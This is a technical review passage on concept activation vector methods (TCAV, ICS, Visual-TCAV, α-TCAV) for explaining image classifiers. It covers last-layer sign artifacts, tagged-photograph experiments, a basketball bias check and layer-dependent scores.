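An irrelevant concept can get mostly positive or mostly negative signs, because all the images share one CAV and an error in it can affect them all in the same way. Suppose the gradient is (0, 1) for every image and the concept's true direction is (1, 0), so the true sensitivity is zero. An estimate of (0.999, 0.04) gives every image a sensitivity of 0.04 and the class a TCAV score of 1. If the estimate is (0.999, −0.04) instead, the score drops to 0, although the average sensitivity only changes from 0.04 to −0.04.

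Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove that a single CAV always gives a score of 0 or 1 where the logit's gradient is the same for every image, as it usually is at the penultimate layer of a convolutional classifier. If $w$ is that gradient, then

$$\text{TCAV} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w\cdot v > 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

No single CAV can therefore produce the ideal score of 0.5 at that layer, even for an irrelevant concept. Schrouff and colleagues used the slope of the probability instead of the logit, which allows some variation between images, but probably not much. Their last-layer results are therefore a good reason not to count signs at that layer, but a weaker reason not to count them at other layers.

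TCAV did better in earlier layers of the same ResNet50. In one early block, its median MCS for "bedroom" was 0.55, close to the ideal, while the average ICS gave 0.10 with a range that included zero.

Training many CAVs offers some protection. If the score flips between 0 and 1 from one CAV to the next, the average is near 0.5 and TCAV's significance test rejects the concept. But the test doesn't reject a tiny effect that always has the same sign, and colour passed it in two of the orientation network's three layers.

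### When the average ICS misses a relevant concept

The average ICS can also be near zero for a concept that the network depends on. When Schrouff and colleagues reduced the number of training examples per activation in BARS from 30 to 0.1, the MCS fell from 45% to 15%. This drop would be expected if badly estimated CAVs bring ICS closer to zero.

Large networks have this problem in their wide early layers. With a black image as the baseline, the MCS for the six BAM concepts was 0.15 to 0.21 at the last layer of the ResNet50, 0.04 to 0.08 one block earlier, and at most 0.02 in the block before that. An analyst who looked only at that block might conclude that the object network does not use the dog concept.

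Schrouff and colleagues added flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs used to train the CAVs. This raised the MCS in most layers with the concept-forgetting baseline, especially in deeper layers. It helped only marginally with the black-image baseline, and it didn't consistently improve the TCAV scores. Penalising large weights in different ways didn't increase the ICS scores. The improvement may have been only partial because altered copies of the same photographs add less information than new photographs would.

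### Zebras and basketball

On ordinary photographs, the two class scores, TCAV and ICS, agreed about the concepts that seem most relevant. Over 100 pictures of zebras, both were high for "zebra", "striped" and "horse", and four network designs gave similar results. The scores differed on "dotted" and "zigzagged", where TCAV was low but ICS was no different from chance, as in the three hand-picked photographs. Both results could hold if a step towards "dotted" lowers the output slightly in nearly every picture, but the actual contribution of dots is too small to distinguish from noise.

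The "basketball" class matters more because Kim and colleagues' original TCAV work had pointed to a racial bias in it. Schrouff and colleagues tested four concepts from the game and two that describe the players, again on 100 pictures and at the last layer. They built the "gender" CAV by contrasting pictures of men and women, and the "race" CAV by contrasting players with lighter and darker skin. They judged skin tone by appearance, and gender by appearance plus the pictures' captions or web links.

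| Concept | Accuracy of the concept classifier | TCAV score | ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | about 99% | 1 | Highest |
| Hoop | about 99% | 1 | Second |
| Floor, jersey | about 99% | 1 | Lower |
| Gender | 94% | 0.85 | Indistinguishable from chance |
| Race | 75% | 0.91 | Indistinguishable from chance |

ICS ranks the concepts from the game, which TCAV can't do because it gives them all a score of 1. The high ICS score for the ball is plausible, since many of ImageNet's "basketball" pictures show only a ball. The TCAV scores for gender and race may also be less informative than they appear. A single CAV usually gives a score close to 0 or 1 at the last layer, so 0.91 could mean that about 91% of the resampled CAVs gave a score near 1, not that 91% of the pictures showed an effect.

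Schrouff and colleagues also tried a few pictures of players from groups that are rare in the class, and the network classified them correctly. They warn that this doesn't prove the network is unbiased. The ICS results don't prove it either, because the "race" classifier was right only 75% of the time and a poorly estimated CAV pushes ICS towards zero.

Opposite effects could also cancel out in the average ICS score. Suppose lighter skin always raises the output, with a sensitivity of 0.2, and players with lighter skin lie 0.5 above the baseline while players with darker skin lie 0.5 below it. Their ICS scores are then 0.1 and −0.1, which average zero if the groups are equally large, while the TCAV score is 1. The whole distribution of ICS scores overlapped with chance, not just its average, so a large effect is unlikely, though a small one could still decide close cases.

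### Photographs with the wrong tag

De Santis and colleagues trained five networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with different shares of lettered tags. They compared both kinds of class score with how each network handled 200 photographs per class with the wrong tag: cucumbers with the taxis' "T", taxis with the zebras' "Z", and zebras with the cucumbers' "C". If the network still recognised the object, they took the object to be more important than the tag, and if the network's accuracy fell, they took the tag to be more important.

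Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training photographs rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks classified as taxis. Visual-TCAV's average attributions for "cucumber" and "zebra" fell along with accuracy, while those for "T" and "C" rose. For "taxi", accuracy and attribution both stayed high until every training photograph had a tag.

The TCAV scores matched the accuracy only for the network trained without tags, where they were high for the objects and neutral or negative for the tags. For the other networks, the scores were high for both objects and tags, even as accuracy fell. De Santis and colleagues conclude that TCAV can't rank objects and tags against each other because it ignores the size of the gradients.

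The choice of layer may be part of the reason. The attributions come from the last convolutional layer, after which these small networks average the feature maps and presumably take a weighted sum. If the TCAV scores were computed there too, each CAV could only give a network a score of 0 or 1, rather than a graded score.

### Is accuracy on conflicting images a ground truth?

De Santis and colleagues call the accuracy an approximate ground truth. It reflects the networks' actual behaviour and doesn't depend on any CAV, so it is better evidence than a test that removes the concept with the same vector that defines the explanation. But it measures how often the networks predict the correct class, not how much each concept contributes.

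Suppose a cucumber adds 6 to the "cucumber" logit, a "T" tag adds some amount to the "taxi" logit, and nothing else matters. The network classifies every such photograph correctly whether the tag adds 1 or 5, but none correctly if it adds 7. In practice, how gradually accuracy falls depends on how much these contributions vary between photographs.

Accuracy can even suggest the wrong concept, as it does with the "Z" tag. The network trained only on tagged photographs got taxis with a "Z" wrong because it took anything without a "C" or "T" for a zebra. De Santis and colleagues looked at what the network did without the "Z" and recognised that it ignored both the "Z" and the taxi. Visual-TCAV gave both an attribution of nearly zero, whereas the simple rule would make the "Z" more important than the taxi.

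The researchers had planted the tags themselves, so they could also have measured each contribution directly by deleting the tag from a photograph and recording the change in every logit. They could then have compared that change with the photograph's attribution. The published comparison is between averages for five networks and three classes, so it supports the average attributions more than any single one.

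### Which images enter the average

Two accurate methods can disagree because they average over different images. Suppose grass contributes 1 to the "golf ball" logit in 40 of 200 photographs and is absent from the rest. Its average contribution is 0.2 over all the photographs, which measures how much grass matters for the class as a whole, and 1 over the photographs with grass, which measures how much it matters when it is present.

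For concepts that appear in only some images of a class, De Santis and colleagues averaged over the images that contain them. They used only church interiors for "pews" and only exteriors for "steeple", so that the score wouldn't depend on how common the concept is. TCAV normally uses every image of the class, including those without the concept, so a low attribution and a high TCAV score for "grass" might both be correct.

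The MCS leaves out the network's mistakes, which separates errors in the explanation from errors in the network. But a class score computed this way can't show which concepts matter when the network is wrong.

### Which layer

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TCAV scores vary between the layers of three networks. For zebras in GoogleNet, "zigzagged" had an average score of 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.23. In one layer, every concept tested had a high score. An analyst who compares a single-image result from one layer with a TCAV score from another can easily mistake this variation for a disagreement between the methods.

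One remedy is to merge the CAVs of all layers into one. Small networks compress each layer's CAV to a common length and align those that represent the same concept. Another network fuses them, and the result is converted back into a CAV for each layer. This cut the standard deviation for "dotted" in GoogleNet from 0.218 to 0.019.

However, the fusion step's training penalises differences in TCAV scores between layers, and weights this penalty three times as heavily as staying close to the original CAVs. The steadier scores therefore show that the training worked, but not that the scores are more accurate. The table gives the average scores for zebras before and after fusion.

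| Network | Striped | Zigzagged |
|---|---|---|
| GoogleNet | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.65 → 0.50 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.59 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.63 |

Fusion separated the two concepts more clearly in GoogleNet, but they ended up tied in ResNet50V2, and "zigzagged" still scored higher in MobileNetV2. A concept may matter more at one layer than at another, and a method that evens out the scores would then hide a real difference between layers. He and colleagues also drew Visual-TCAV maps with the fused vectors. These maps covered less of the sky around a zebra, but the researchers judged them by eye.

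Aslam and colleagues use the penultimate layer's score as a quick substitute for the scores of nearby layers. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average difference between their TCAV scores. With CAVs equivalent to the difference of means, agreement with the penultimate layer mostly stayed above 0.75 for layers up to four before it, across four network designs and five image or text datasets.

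That is only moderate agreement. If the penultimate layer gives every concept a score of 0 or 1, a layer that gives every concept 0.5 already has an agreement of 0.5. The substitute also can't help explain single predictions, because the penultimate layer's sensitivity is the same for every image.

### Graded votes instead of signs

The random choice of examples can change the TCAV score even at a fixed layer. Wenkmann and Garreau note that the same analysis might give 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Using more random photographs makes the CAV more stable, but doesn't necessarily stabilise the TCAV score. If the true sensitivity is zero, the estimate gets closer to zero with more data but is still equally likely to be positive or negative. Averaging over several CAVs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs.

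Schnoor and colleagues designed α-TCAV to get a similar benefit from one CAV by replacing each image's yes-or-no vote with a graded one. Write $S_i$ for the sensitivity of image $i$ and $\tau_i$ for its standard deviation over the CAVs that other samples of examples would have produced. For $m$ images, the class score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

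Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how sharply the vote responds, and a very large $\kappa$ gives the ordinary TCAV score.

With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is the probability that the image's true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed errors and no prior preference for either sign. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as an average over $s$ CAVs trained on equal parts of the data, and its variance is no larger.

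Suppose every zebra photograph has a sensitivity of 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The TCAV score is 1, but the graded score with $\kappa = 1$ is 0.58. If another sample gives −0.001 for every photograph, the TCAV score drops to 0 and the graded score to 0.42.

Graded votes reflect how certain the sign is, not how much the concept contributes. If two concepts have sensitivities of 0.2 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, both get votes of almost 1. α-TCAV therefore can't separate stripes from grass in the example with five photographs. A score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it may come from votes near 0.5 on every image or from votes near 1 on half the images and near 0 on the rest.

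Schnoor and colleagues tested the method on ten attributes and ten species from the CUB bird photographs, drawing the examples 250 times in each setting. The version matched to the average over several CAVs had the lowest variance, and ordinary TCAV had the highest. The concept rankings hardly changed.

The definition of the correct direction caused a larger disagreement. One reference CAV came from all birds with and without an attribute, and another came from differences within each species. The share of images with a positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two, because the difference across all birds partly reflects which species have the attribute, and graded votes can't correct this.

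### When direction is the question

Counting signs is a reasonable choice when an analyst wants to know whether a concept raises or lowers the output, not by how much. In the basketball example with equal numbers of players on both sides of the baseline, the average ICS was zero even though lighter skin always raised the output. In a real case from BARS, the orientation network's ICS for orientation was about 50% for vertical bars and −50% for horizontal ones, so the average over all the pictures would be close to zero even though orientation was the one concept the network used.

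A sign count also needs no baseline, and one extreme photograph can't dominate it. It is less affected by differences in scale between layers and networks. De Santis and colleagues criticize TCAV based on their tag experiment, but they still consider it useful for checking whether a network has learned to associate a concept with a class.

These advantages depend on a CAV with the right sign. A distractor can reverse the sign of the sensitivity, so the difference of means is the safer vector. The analyst should also avoid the last layer, repeat the analysis with new examples, and check the size of the effect before calling it important.

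Sensitivity can also reveal a risk from concepts missing from the test photographs. If none of the zebra photographs contains a fence, a sound attribution for "fence" is zero in all of them. But if a step towards "fence" would raise the "zebra" logit in nearly all of them, the network may have learned to associate zebras with enclosures. The analyst can then add fences to photographs of horses and count how many the network classifies as zebras.
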